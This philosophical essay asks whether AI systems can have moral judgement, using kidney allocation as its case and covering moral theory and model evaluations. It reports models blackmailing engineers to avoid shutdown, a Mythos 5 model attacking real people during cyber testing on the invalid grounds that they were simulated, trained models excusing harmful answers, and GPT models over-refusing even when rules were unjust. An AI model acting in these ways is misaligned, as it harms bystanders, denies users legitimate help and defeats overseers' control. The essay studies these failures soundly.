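A developer who decides what a system should predict is also choosing between such measures, and this choice is easy to miss. A system that predicts who will be alive five years after a transplant would rate A and B equally, since both would be alive. One that predicts who will die within five years without a transplant would put B first, and one that predicts years gained would put A first. All three could be perfectly accurate. In the bail studies, the law had largely settled what judges should predict, which is partly why researchers could say whether judges or algorithms did better.

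A badly chosen target has already harmed patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the extra care programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

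The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, their measure of the bias fell by 84%.

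## Judgement acquired by experience, and whether an algorithm can have it

Even with perfect forecasts, a hospital needs someone to decide whether the years of life a treatment would add matter more than the years a patient has waited for it. It would normally choose a person with long experience, and not only because she has learned more facts. Aristotle thought that practical judgement itself comes from experience.

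Aristotle compared learning to be good with learning a craft. People become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre, and they become just by doing just things, a process philosophers call habituation. But people also become bad lyre players by playing the lyre, so a learner needs someone to correct her. If her training goes well, she also comes to enjoy acting well. Aristotle noticed that young people can be excellent at geometry but don't seem to have practical judgement, because it deals with particular cases and they have not lived through enough of them.

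### From following rules to seeing what to do

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described this process in more detail in their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*. They divided the learning of a skill into five stages, which they later applied to ethics. The example of the driver below is based on theirs, and the example of the doctor is invented.

| Stage | A driver | A doctor giving bad news |
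|---|---|---|
| Novice | Changes gear at a fixed speed | Tells every patient everything, because that is the rule |
| Advanced beginner | Also listens to the engine | Recognises signs that a patient has heard enough |
| Competent | Picks a goal, such as saving time, and drives accordingly | Decides what the conversation has to achieve, and feels bad if it fails |
| Proficient | Senses on a wet bend that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake | Sees at once that the patient is frightened, then works out what to say |
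| Expert | Slows down without having to decide | Finds the right words without having to work them out |

To show that experts don't rely on calculation, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, add up numbers while playing very fast chess against a slightly weaker opponent. He still more than held his own. They concluded that an expert who is asked for her rules will recite the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses.

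The comparison with driving has a weakness. A driver who takes a bend too fast learns of the mistake when the car skids, whereas an official who gives a kidney to the wrong patient may never find out. She could learn from regret instead, but only if she regrets the decisions she got wrong. Otherwise, long experience could make her more confident without improving her judgement.

### Rules for applying rules

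If the Dreyfuses are right, experts don't use rules. Immanuel Kant had argued in 1781 that nobody could get by on rules alone. His argument has four steps:

1. To apply a rule, a person has to decide whether the case in front of her falls under it.
2. If she needs a second rule to decide that, she has to decide whether the case falls under the second rule too.
3. That would take a third rule, and so on without end.
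4. People do manage to apply rules, so at some point they must do it without a further rule.

Kant used "judgement" to mean the ability to tell which rule fits a case, and he thought that people could practise it but not be taught it. A doctor may know every rule in the textbook and still fail to see which one fits her patient.

Kant's argument is sound, but it leaves open what ends the series of rules. In a person, a trained ability ends it, and in a computer the circuitry does, because a processor is built to carry out instructions without looking up a rule for doing so. So the argument doesn't show that only a person can apply a rule.

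Ludwig Wittgenstein's version is harder to answer. He imagined a teacher who trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and checks his work as far as 1,000. The pupil then continues with 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and he insists that he is going on in the same way. His answers fit a perfectly definite rule, in which the *n*th number is

2*n* if *n* is at most 500, and 4*n* − 1,000 if *n* is greater than 500.

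Every number the teacher checked fits both this rule and the one she had in mind. She could explain what she meant by "the same way", but he could misunderstand the explanation too. Wittgenstein thought that people still agree about such things because they share natural reactions, training and customs, which he called a form of life.

John McDowell applied this to ethics in his 1979 article "Virtue and Reason". He described a kind person as someone with a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. Critics may object that her choices can't be rational or consistent without an underlying principle, even one she can't state. McDowell replied that even arithmetic doesn't meet this standard. We can rely on the next person to continue the series with 1,002 only because people trained as we are do continue it that way. So a kind person can be consistent without a code. McDowell also thought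 that any code, however subtle, would eventually give an answer that strikes a good person as wrong. He had no proof of this, but cases like the missed dialysis sessions make it plausible.

### What a machine would have to share

Graff (2024) draws on McDowell and other followers of Aristotle to argue that machines are unlikely to have full moral sensitivity. On this account, moral sensitivity is a practical skill that no set of rules captures, like playing jazz. It also resembles perception, since people can see that a remark was cruel as directly as they recognise a friend.

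Graff first considers machines that follow stated rules. Suppose a care robot reminds an elderly man to take his medicine, and he refuses. Its rule might be to alert his family whenever a refusal could put his life at risk, but whether it should do so depends on how clearly he is thinking and on what his family is like. Limiting the rule to families who show appropriate concern would require defining appropriate concern, which people show through their tone of voice, how often they visit and much else. Some morally relevant features of a situation may never recur. Martha Nussbaum, whom Graff follows here, points out that what someone owes a friend can depend on a history that only the two of them share.

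Neural networks avoid this difficulty because they can learn which features matter without anyone listing them. Graff objects that they may continue a series of moral examples the way Wittgenstein's pupil continued his. For example, a robot trained to keep its patient away from gluten may have learned to keep him away from anything that looks like bread, and nobody would notice the error until gluten-free bread became available. A child who has done something wrong hears the tone of her mother's voice and has to imagine how the other child felt, whereas a network gets only a label such as "wrong".

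Graff concedes that a trained system could in principle do the right thing at least as often as good people do, but argues that nobody could reliably know this beforehand, because a system can have a good record so far whether it has learned the right lesson or a wrong one. This is a much weaker conclusion than saying machines can't have judgement, and testing can partly address the problem. A tester who suspects that the robot is reacting to shape can show it a gluten-free loaf, but only if she thinks of that test.

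The argument also applies better to networks trained on labels than to current language models. Language models have learned from many written explanations of why things are wrong, and a user can correct them in words or ask them to consider someone else's point of view. Any of them could explain what gluten-free bread is. The difficulty is now almost the reverse of the one Graff describes. We trust a person's judgement partly because she gives fitting reasons and seems to see the point of a correction. Language models learn to do both fluently from human writing, so doing them is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person.

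Graff thinks that rule-following machines could work where people can list nearly everything that matters and want decisions to be impersonal. One example is triage after a disaster, for which most countries already use checklists or similar procedures. But not every public decision is like this. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly because of innocent mistakes on forms. Some politicians and journalists partly blamed the office's reliance on checklists and algorithms, which left officials too little freedom to consider each family's case.

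### From "no rule book" to "no program"

McDowell's argument applies to systems that follow written rules, and trained networks don't. A phone can recognise its owner's face, though nobody can write down rules for doing so. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network that reached grandmaster strength in fast chess against people without searching ahead. It took in the position and picked a move, which is close to what the Dreyfuses thought experts did.

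Some philosophers who deny that ethics can be codified have drawn the same conclusion. According to Graff, Jonathan Dancy suggested in 1999 that neural networks might help explain moral learning. Marcello Guarini later trained a network on the moral intuitions of 60 students, and it handled new examples with some accuracy.

A network's arithmetic follows rules, but in that sense so do a kind person's neurons, if the brain obeys the laws of physics. Nobody thinks this refutes McDowell, because the laws of physics are not rules about kindness. If regular processes in a brain can produce judgement that no rule book captures, it is hard to see why those in a computer could not.

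Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, would reject this comparison. They allow for the sake of argument that a machine trained on many praiseworthy decisions could reach the moral level of a nice teenager, who has good habits and does well in ordinary situations. A wise adult also knows when to break a rule and what to do instead. Suppose someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, and then gets the chance to hear a band he has wanted to see all his life, in a town too far away to return from the same night. A teenager might insist on keeping the promise. Groff and Symons expect a machine to be equally rigid, because it would need further training to learn when other things matter more than promises. That training could also conflict with something else, which brings back Kant's regress.

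Training doesn't have to come in separate layers, though. A chess network learns from the same games that a queen is valuable and when to give one up. Human writing similarly includes many examples of people breaking small promises for good and bad reasons, and current language models can discuss the geranium example sensibly.

Groff and Symons also have a more basic reason for thinking that no trained system could have practical judgement. They define it as a power whose exercise follows no regular pattern, not even a statistical one. But whether people have such a power is then an open question. They accept that their view requires a metaphysics in which things act from their own powers, not according to laws. Readers who don't share that metaphysics can agree that wise people break rules well and still think that something regular in the brain makes this possible.

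The German philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin argues that algorithms can only optimise, so they cannot deliberate. Optimising means choosing whatever produces the most of some quantity. A person who deliberates considers reasons, and some reasons are not quantities. If a competent patient has refused an operation, a good surgeon does not ask how many extra years of life would outweigh the refusal.

Nida-Rümelin is right about refusals, as the developers of MedEthEx found when no set of weights could express their ethicist's verdicts. But their program then learned a rule under which a fully autonomous refusal takes priority whatever is at stake, so an algorithm need not trade everything against everything else. A system trained by optimisation also doesn't have to optimise when it runs. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, but the people it produced don't spend their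 lives trying to have as many children as possible. The remaining worry is that training may teach a system to ignore the patient if the reward function gives points for finishing the operation and deducts none for ignoring the patient.

### What experience adds to examples

Even if networks can learn without rules, their training may be a poor substitute for experience. The Dreyfuses thought that learners improve partly because they care how things turn out. In a 1988 article they were fairly hopeful about neural networks, but wrote that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a body that could be hurt. A transplant doctor who has sat with the family of a patient who died waiting knows something about six years on a waiting list that is missing from the number alone.

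Language models have learned from what such doctors and families wrote, which conveys less than having been there but much more than the number alone. Experiments could test whether learning from written accounts rather than direct experience affects their decisions. The lack of direct experience might explain why models that could list the considerations in an openly stated dilemma missed what mattered in stories like the one about the cat and the three thin children. But many people missed it too, although they had all experienced childhood themselves, so lack of experience may not be the whole explanation.

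Another worry is that a finished program cannot deal with situations its makers did not foresee. Génova and colleagues come close to this worry when they complain that a learned system still follows a code mechanically. Kant's later work helps to make it precise by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. In determining judgement, a person already has the rule and decides whether a case falls under it, as a referee decides whether a player handled the ball deliberately. In reflecting judgement, she has only the case and looks for a general idea that makes sense of it. Hannah Arendt thought that politics mostly needs the second kind, because it presents people with situations that have precedents but no rules. She complained that the officials who planned the American war in Vietnam had relied on calculation when they should have used judgement.

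A program that scores kidney patients cannot do this, because somebody has already chosen its inputs and the quantity it maximises, and it has no way to evaluate either choice.

A language model is less restricted than that, because it accepts any description and can point out that the form leaves something out. It can also react to things that nobody had heard of when its training ended, if someone describes them. But it does not normally keep learning from its own decisions. An official who regrets a choice she made in March may choose differently in April, while a model will make the same mistake until its developers retrain it or change its instructions. The developers also decide which of its decisions were mistakes.

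### Explaining the reasons to a model

Developers have nevertheless tried to train judgement directly, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is the fullest public account of such an attempt. *Living constitutions* (2026) contrasts the January 2026 version with the first, from 2023, which consisted of short, precise rules drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the newer version, Anthropic argues for almost everything it asks of the models.

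Anthropic gives two reasons for preferring judgement to rules. One is that Claude is capable enough for people to treat it like an experienced professional, who does not work from a rigid checklist. The other is that training a model to follow a rule can change how it behaves in situations the rule does not cover. Suppose developers train Claude always to recommend professional help when someone mentions their feelings, even when this is unhelpful. Claude may conclude that it is the sort of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and then act that way elsewhere. This is Wittgenstein's problem in practice, because the model continues the series in a way that its teachers did not intend. Anthropic's remedy is to explain the reason for each rule, ideally so well that Claude could have written the rule itself.

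Claude's role under this document differs from that of Aristotle's wise person in two ways. First, Claude talks to so many people that Anthropic suggests it imagine a thousand different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them, which is closer to setting a policy than to judging a particular case. Second, Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its ethical reasoning, because imperfect training may have given it bad values without anyone noticing. A hospital similarly supervises even a gifted trainee. The few absolute rules, such as never helping to make biological weapons, hold whatever arguments someone offers against them.

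There is some evidence that explaining reasons works. Earlier research found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. According to an excerpt from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), training on documents about the constitution and stories about a well-behaved AI could cut such behaviour to less than a third of its previous level, although this material had nothing to do with the test scenarios. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could draw different values from identical later training if they had first learned from documents describing different principles.

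In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether such training lasts. They taught a small open model a mock constitution with five rules, including rules against causing harm and against cheating on tests. One version gave no reasons, another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other rules from a duty to support American interests. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests disguised in a particular way.

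Without the constitution, the model's rate of harmful answers to disguised requests rose from 8% to 82% after 60 steps of this training. The models with a constitution had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps their rate was nearly as high as that of the model without one. The type of reason made little difference. But American interests are an odd reason not to hurt people, and the experiment used one small model, so the result is weak evidence against giving good reasons to a large model.

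In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution first reasoned that their rules did not cover the request. The model without one did this in only 34% of its harmful answers. The constitution therefore still had some effect, because the models that had learned it usually produced an excuse. Wittgenstein pointed out that someone with enough ingenuity can make almost any act fit a rule. Khursheed and colleagues mention that Li and colleagues found less of this reinterpretation when models learned the values behind their rules, though Li and colleagues did not then reward their models for breaking those rules.

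### Whether the judgement governs what it does

Aristotle would have credited someone with practical judgement only if she gave good answers and acted on them. Researchers test whether a model meets the second condition by comparing its answers about what is right with the choices it then makes.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, described two patients who needed the same kidney. One had never done anything to damage his health, while the other had, for example by drinking heavily. On a five-point scale, people rated the second patient's responsibility for his behaviour at 4.42 on average, and 12 language models, seven of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, rated it at 4.43. In a related set of cases, where the second patient had since given up the habit, the researchers asked who should get the kidney:

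| | Gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without extended reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 9.4% |

Most of the models nearly always chose to decide at random. They also rated deciding by the patient's habits as more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9). When models with extended reasoning held the patient highly responsible and still chose at random, they usually acknowledged his responsibility in their written reasoning, then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment. This is consistent, since a doctor can think that a smoker brought his illness on himself and also think that this should not affect his treatment.

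Hosseini and colleagues mostly read the results this way, although they also describe a deficit in turning moral knowledge into action, which doesn't fit well with that reading. Their models still preferred chance after several rewordings, whereas models in the earlier kidney study rarely chose to flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues think the difference arises because their two patients were alike in every other way. Responsibility also influenced the choice somewhat. Models without extended reasoning gave the kidney to the first patient 37.4% of the time when the other patient had known the risks, but only 12.6% of the time when he'd had no easy way to find out. However, these were all answers to a questionnaire, so they don't show what the models would do during a task.

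An incident in July 2026 is evidence about conduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 when the model attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off.

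Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, so the incident may not be a direct test of it.

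No principle of fairness reconciles the model's answer with its conduct. Perhaps its reasoning during the task did not address the question, or perhaps it did and produced an excuse, as happened in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment. Either way, the model's ability to recognise harm did not reliably control what it did.

People have the same problem, which Aristotle discussed at length. He compared someone who acts against what he knows to a drunk reciting verses, who can say the words without properly understanding them. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus to give a talk, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, but only 10% of those in a great hurry did. Giving a talk about the Good Samaritan made no clear difference. Presumably nearly all of the students would have said that people should help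 a man in that state.

The students' hurry is similar to the pressure that training puts on a model to complete its task. Hosseini and colleagues note that in people the gap usually comes from self-interest or pressure. Pressure to finish may be enough to cause it in a machine that has no interests of its own. But a hospital knows much more about how its surgeons behave under pressure than about how a model released last month does, because the surgeons' colleagues have watched them for years.

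The hospital could test its software by giving it a long list of tasks, one of which it could finish faster by altering a patient's record without permission, and not mentioning ethics. This would teach the hospital more than asking the software whether such an alteration is wrong, which it would almost certainly answer correctly. If the software alters the record, the hospital should count this as a failure, even if the software noted in its reasoning that the patient was probably not real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that anyone who tests models count such cases as failures, since Mythos 5 reasoned much the same way about people who were real.

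## Whether correct verdicts would be enough

Suppose the hospital's software altered no records and its verdicts about kidneys were as good as any surgeon's. Many people would still hesitate to let it decide. They might doubt that it chose A for the right reasons, or object that it feels nothing and that nobody could hold it to account.

### The right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise the first of these doubts about weapons that choose their own targets. They argue that even if such a weapon decided as well as a human soldier, it would not decide for the right reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who kills only people he is permitted to kill but does not care about the harm he does. Many people would still not want him in the army.

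Purves and colleagues claim only that this makes the weapon's decisions worse in one respect. If the weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, that might matter more. People also accept some procedures that involve no motive, such as a lottery for a kidney. The hospital can have a good reason for using a lottery, which it can explain to the loser. Software could be acceptable in the same way, provided the hospital knows which considerations determine the software's verdicts. Otherwise, the hospital has no reason of its own for choosing one patient over another.

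There is also a practical worry, which is that a system with the wrong reasons may fail on the next case. Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, address this in "A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models", published in Nature in February 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable verdicts, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter morally. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of one co-author's university, summarises the problems they find in current tests:

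- Language models have learned from much of the internet, including the standard moral dilemmas and what experts wrote about them. A good answer may therefore be a remembered one.
- Small changes in format can reverse a verdict. In one case, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to pick from a list or write a short reply.
- What matters morally depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not usually when the lie protects a surprise party, and it is no better on a Monday than on a Tuesday. A test has to show that a model can tell these changes apart.
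- Norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, so one set of answers will not suit everyone.

Haas and colleagues propose testing models on cases they have not seen, to catch models that guess what the tester wants to hear. In one, artificial insemination makes a father his own child's half-brother, as would happen if a man donated sperm to his son's wife. A model that relied on similarity to familiar cases might condemn this as incest. Haas and colleagues also want testers to vary the wording, format and details of each case, much as the hospital could vary A's record of missed sessions. They suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. Joshua May, a co-author, does not think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

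In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar describes an experiment that shows why a good verdict is weak evidence of competence. His group asked models for help getting around rules. Some of the rules were unjust or absurd, and in other cases a refusal was clearly justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition, so they would have scored well on a test that included only the cases where refusal was justified. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better.

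Few published tests could detect this. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but one had the models give verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer. Thirty-three had the models justify their verdicts, but none checked whether the verdicts depended on those justifications.

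### The same verdict on different grounds

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons people and models give. They took 500 short items from an older ethics test, and three people judged each one. The three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority's verdict on 88% to 89% of the items, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

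People and models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. In one item, somebody asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the items about excuses, the leading models chose "morally wrong" as the main reason 57% of the time, while people most often chose "irrelevant". People also cited promise-keeping much more than the models did.

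The table shows how closely the reasons matched. Each person or model could choose several principles. Agreement on principles is the number that both members of a pair chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. Agreement on main reasons is the share of pairs that gave the same main reason.

| | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs, principles | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
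| Excuses, principles | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Excuses, main reason | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Justice, main reason | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The human annotators disagreed with one another about reasons almost as much as they disagreed with the models, so the low figures in the middle column are less alarming than they look. It is more worrying that the models resembled one another and differed from the annotators in the same direction. The annotators were also a narrow group of five people with a broadly Central European background.

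Machidon and colleagues warn that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. A tester can get closer to the real grounds by changing the case so that different grounds lead to different verdicts. If the driver says, "No, because I borrowed this car," the excuse is still irrelevant but no longer involves theft. A model that rejected the original excuse only because of the theft should accept the new one.

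The same method works for the kidney. One system might choose A because A would gain 18 years, and another because A is young. They would agree about A and B, and probably about most other pairs, since younger patients usually gain more. But if the choice were between B and a 25-year-old who would gain only two years, the first system would choose B and the second would choose the 25-year-old.

A system could pass such tests one at a time and still have no settled view. Snoswell and colleagues therefore list four marks of a reasonable agent: its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them adequately, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are reasonable. The last matters because other people can anticipate reasonable mistakes. A hospital can guard against an official who is too optimistic about survival, but not against one whose errors follow no recognisable pattern.

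Lazar's group tested whether models' values were consistent. They wrote sets of seven statements in which a good or bad feature grew step by step. For instance, the number of lives saved might rise from one to a thousand. Models then chose between each statement and a fixed alternative, and a consistent model would choose the statements more often as they improved. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this measure, compared with 10% for a model that had only learned to predict text. This is a large improvement, but the remaining inconsistency would be worrying in a person, such as a surgeon who sometimes valued saving ten lives less than saving five.

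Lazar is more optimistic than May. He thinks models' reasoning about individual written cases is already good or soon will be, and Zhu and Lazar argue that sceptics have overstated the evidence against it. But he acknowledges that his group has mostly tested whether models recognise and understand reasons, not whether they act on them. So he and May disagree partly about how much "competence" should cover.

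### A son and his father

Even if a system has the right reasons, it might not be the one to ask. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines Adam, an only child whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Zack is a philosopher who has argued all his life for doing what is best for the greatest number, though he has often put his own family first.

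Adam loves his father and does not know what to do. A friend tells him about an app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethicists would give. Adam installs it, follows its suggestion and sleeps easily that night.

Sparrow thinks that Adam has hardly made a moral decision. He contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate mortgage payments, and Charles, who accepts a mechanic's advice about a strange noise in his car. Neither Brian nor Charles is being shallow, and if the advice turns out to be wrong, each can say that he did the sensible thing. If Adam comes to think that he should have kept his father alive, he will not have that comfort, and his remorse will be about his own decision, not the app's. Sparrow follows the philosopher Raimond Gaita in concluding that a moral problem, unlike a sum, belongs to a particular person.

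Sparrow also thinks the value of moral advice depends on who gives it. A woman who once had to make the same decision about her own father may help Adam with words that would sound banal on a tea towel. Her life gives the words weight, and he can see in her face that she means them. A machine has no such life and no face, so Sparrow thinks it can advise Adam only as a book can.

But Adam would have been just as shallow if he had telephoned the ethicists themselves and done what they said, because his mistake was to defer without thinking. Sparrow accepts that moral theories can clarify a decision whoever explains them, and that asking for advice can be a way of taking a decision seriously. The app could have prompted Adam to consider whether Zack's theory or his behaviour was the better guide to what Zack would have wanted, then left the decision to Adam. Little in Sparrow's argument counts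 against using an app this way, although it does rule out letting one decide for him.

The argument is weaker in the kidney case, because the transplant official is not deciding about her own father and patients should get the same treatment whichever official is on duty. Sparrow would reply that the people who design the software or choose to use it still make a moral decision. That seems right, but they make it earlier and about a whole class of patients, and these decision-makers might never meet B.

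### Consciousness and feeling

Sparrow also doubts that a machine could feel remorse. Some philosophers go further and say that nothing without feelings can be a moral agent. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) collects their arguments and tries to answer them. Semler uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, such as the feeling of pain.

Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms are "moral zombies", which cannot respond to moral reasons because they cannot feel moved by them. Raffaele Rodogno compares a being without moral emotions to a blind person with a device that identifies colours. The blind person could say which things are red, but Rodogno thinks she would miss connections that depend on how red looks, such as its link to people's moods. In his view, someone who had never felt moral emotions would similarly fail to grasp what "morally wrong" means.

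Semler imagines philosophers helping engineers to build a robot with every ability they want except consciousness. To be a moral agent, it would have to be able to act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Semler argues that it could have all four of the abilities this requires:

- Acting intentionally. This takes beliefs and desires, but people can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without feeling anything in particular.
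- Having moral concepts. The robot would not know how pain feels, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is bad. The blind person has the concept of red, even if she lacks part of it.
- Responding to moral reasons. Suppose the quickest way home would injure a bystander. The robot has to notice this, count it against that route and take another, and it would have gone the quick way if nobody had been there.
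- Understanding. Semler uses Hills's account of moral understanding and argues that none of the abilities it lists requires feeling anything.

Psychopaths seem to be a counterexample. They are good at working out what other people feel, but they don't share those feelings, and many of them treat others badly. Elisa Aaltola concludes that moral agency requires sharing other people's feelings. Semler replies that psychopaths may understand morality perfectly well but lack the motivation to follow it, which would make them moral agents, though bad ones.

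Semler argues persuasively that lack of consciousness would not rule out the abilities needed to work out what to do, though the argument doesn't show that any existing system has them. It is less persuasive about responsibility. Semler thinks that a robot which helped a stranger because helping was right would deserve praise, although praise meant to make it happy would be pointless. Blame is harder to apply to a robot, because people who have been wronged often want the wrongdoer to feel sorry. A robot could admit what it did, repair the damage and never do it again. That would give B's family much of what they could want, but they could not take its apology as a sign of remorse.

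### Who answers for the decision

If a surgeon gives a kidney to the wrong patient, people can blame her, ask for her reasons, and make her or the hospital repair the harm. Formosa and Ryan discuss the fear that machines create a "responsibility gap" in *Making Moral Machines*. Because the machine makes some decisions on its own, its developers and owners may not be fully responsible for them, but the machine may not be responsible either.

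Formosa and Ryan think that laws and conventions can fill this gap. Owners can be responsible for what their dogs do without controlling their every move. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin have proposed that all users of driverless cars pay a tax or insurance premium to cover the harm the cars cause. A similar fund could compensate B's family.

Compensation will not satisfy people who want to see somebody punished, a problem that John Danaher calls the "retribution gap". But often somebody will be to blame for ordinary carelessness, such as a hospital that skipped its tests or a developer that concealed a fault. If everyone was careful and the software still failed, punishing one of them would be unjust, just as it would be if a well-tested drug had a rare side effect. Punishing the software instead would be odd. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military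 robots should be able to respond appropriately to blame, since they will sometimes make mistakes. Responding to blame could make the robots better, but it does not mean that they deserve it.

To give B's family a reason for the decision, the official needs to know which facts decided the case and be willing to defend them as good reasons. Otherwise, she has to overrule the software. Insurance and a corrected program don't give the family a reason. An excellent record doesn't explain why B lost either, and the same would be true if the hospital had merely accepted a human expert's verdicts.

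### The case for building moral machines

Formosa and Ryan want developers to build artificial moral agents, meaning machines that make ethical judgements and act on them without a person's input at the time. These machines would not have to be conscious. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins had argued that developers should make machines safe instead of moral. Formosa and Ryan agree with them about toasters, but they describe three situations in which safety is not enough:

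- Doing nothing would allow harm. A safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not pull anyone out either.
- The machine cannot protect everyone. A driverless car may have to hit one person or another, and a robot nurse may have too little medicine to go round.
- Safety conflicts with something else. A care robot designed only for safety might insist that a patient take his medicine after he has competently refused it.

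They do not want machines to handle every such case alone, but sometimes there is no time to ask anyone.

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, reply that people created this need when they decided to let cars drive themselves, and could decide otherwise. That is true, but if driverless cars would save thousands of lives a year, as Formosa and Ryan expect, there is a strong moral reason to allow them. Sison and Redín also argue that a machine can choose only the means to a goal that its algorithm sets. A chess player aims to win, which is separate from the player, whereas a person acting ethically aims partly to be good. This may show that a driverless car is not a moral agent in Aristotle's sense, but the car would still need some way to take account of the people it might hit.

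The argument from lack of time does not apply to the kidney decision, because the hospital has hours to consult people. Formosa and Ryan also take seriously the danger that people will lose moral skills they no longer use. If surgeons left every kidney decision to software for ten years, few of them might still be able to tell when it was wrong. Formosa and Ryan see this danger as a reason to be careful about which tasks people hand over, but not as a reason to avoid building moral machines.

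### What better tests could settle

Suppose a future system handled cases unlike any it had seen, changed its verdict when, and only when, the relevant facts changed, and acted on its verdicts even under pressure to finish a task. Haas and colleagues would then have much of the evidence of competence they ask for, at least for the cultures the tests covered. The official could also tell B's family what decided the case, because the tests would have shown which facts the system responds to.

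These results would not show whether the system felt anything. If Semler is right, a system without consciousness could pass every test, so passing them would not persuade anyone who thinks moral agency requires feeling. Purves and colleagues could still object if they think acting for the right reasons means caring about the people affected. And since blame or punishment would not make the system suffer, people who want someone to suffer for a wrong would still have to find someone else.

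A hospital could still use the system's verdicts, as long as someone there was prepared to answer for them, and Adam could still ask the system for advice. But he would have to decide about his father himself, even if the system had never been wrong.

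## Which parts of a moral decision to hand over

A hospital that accepts responsibility for how it allocates kidneys still has to choose how much of the work software should do. It could apply a public rule mechanically. It could use software that only predicts what will happen to each patient, or software that lists the acceptable choices and flags the hard ones. It could also have software propose a decision for an official to confirm, or let software decide alone. The public rule has the longest record, because transplant services have ranked patients this way for decades.

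### How the United States ranks kidney patients

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which works under federal oversight, sets the US rules for allocating organs from dead donors. When a kidney becomes available, a computer applies the rules and produces a ranked list of patients. People chose every number in the rules, and a clerk with enough time could do the ranking by hand.

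The kidney allocation rules that took effect in October 2024 give adults one point for each year of waiting, usually counted from the start of dialysis (OPTN, 2024). Someone who once donated an organ gets four points, the same as for four years of waiting. Patients also get more points the more donors' kidneys their antibodies would attack, because fewer kidneys suit them. A patient who would react to 20% of donors gets 0.08 extra points, rising to 24.4 at 98% and 202.1 at 100%.

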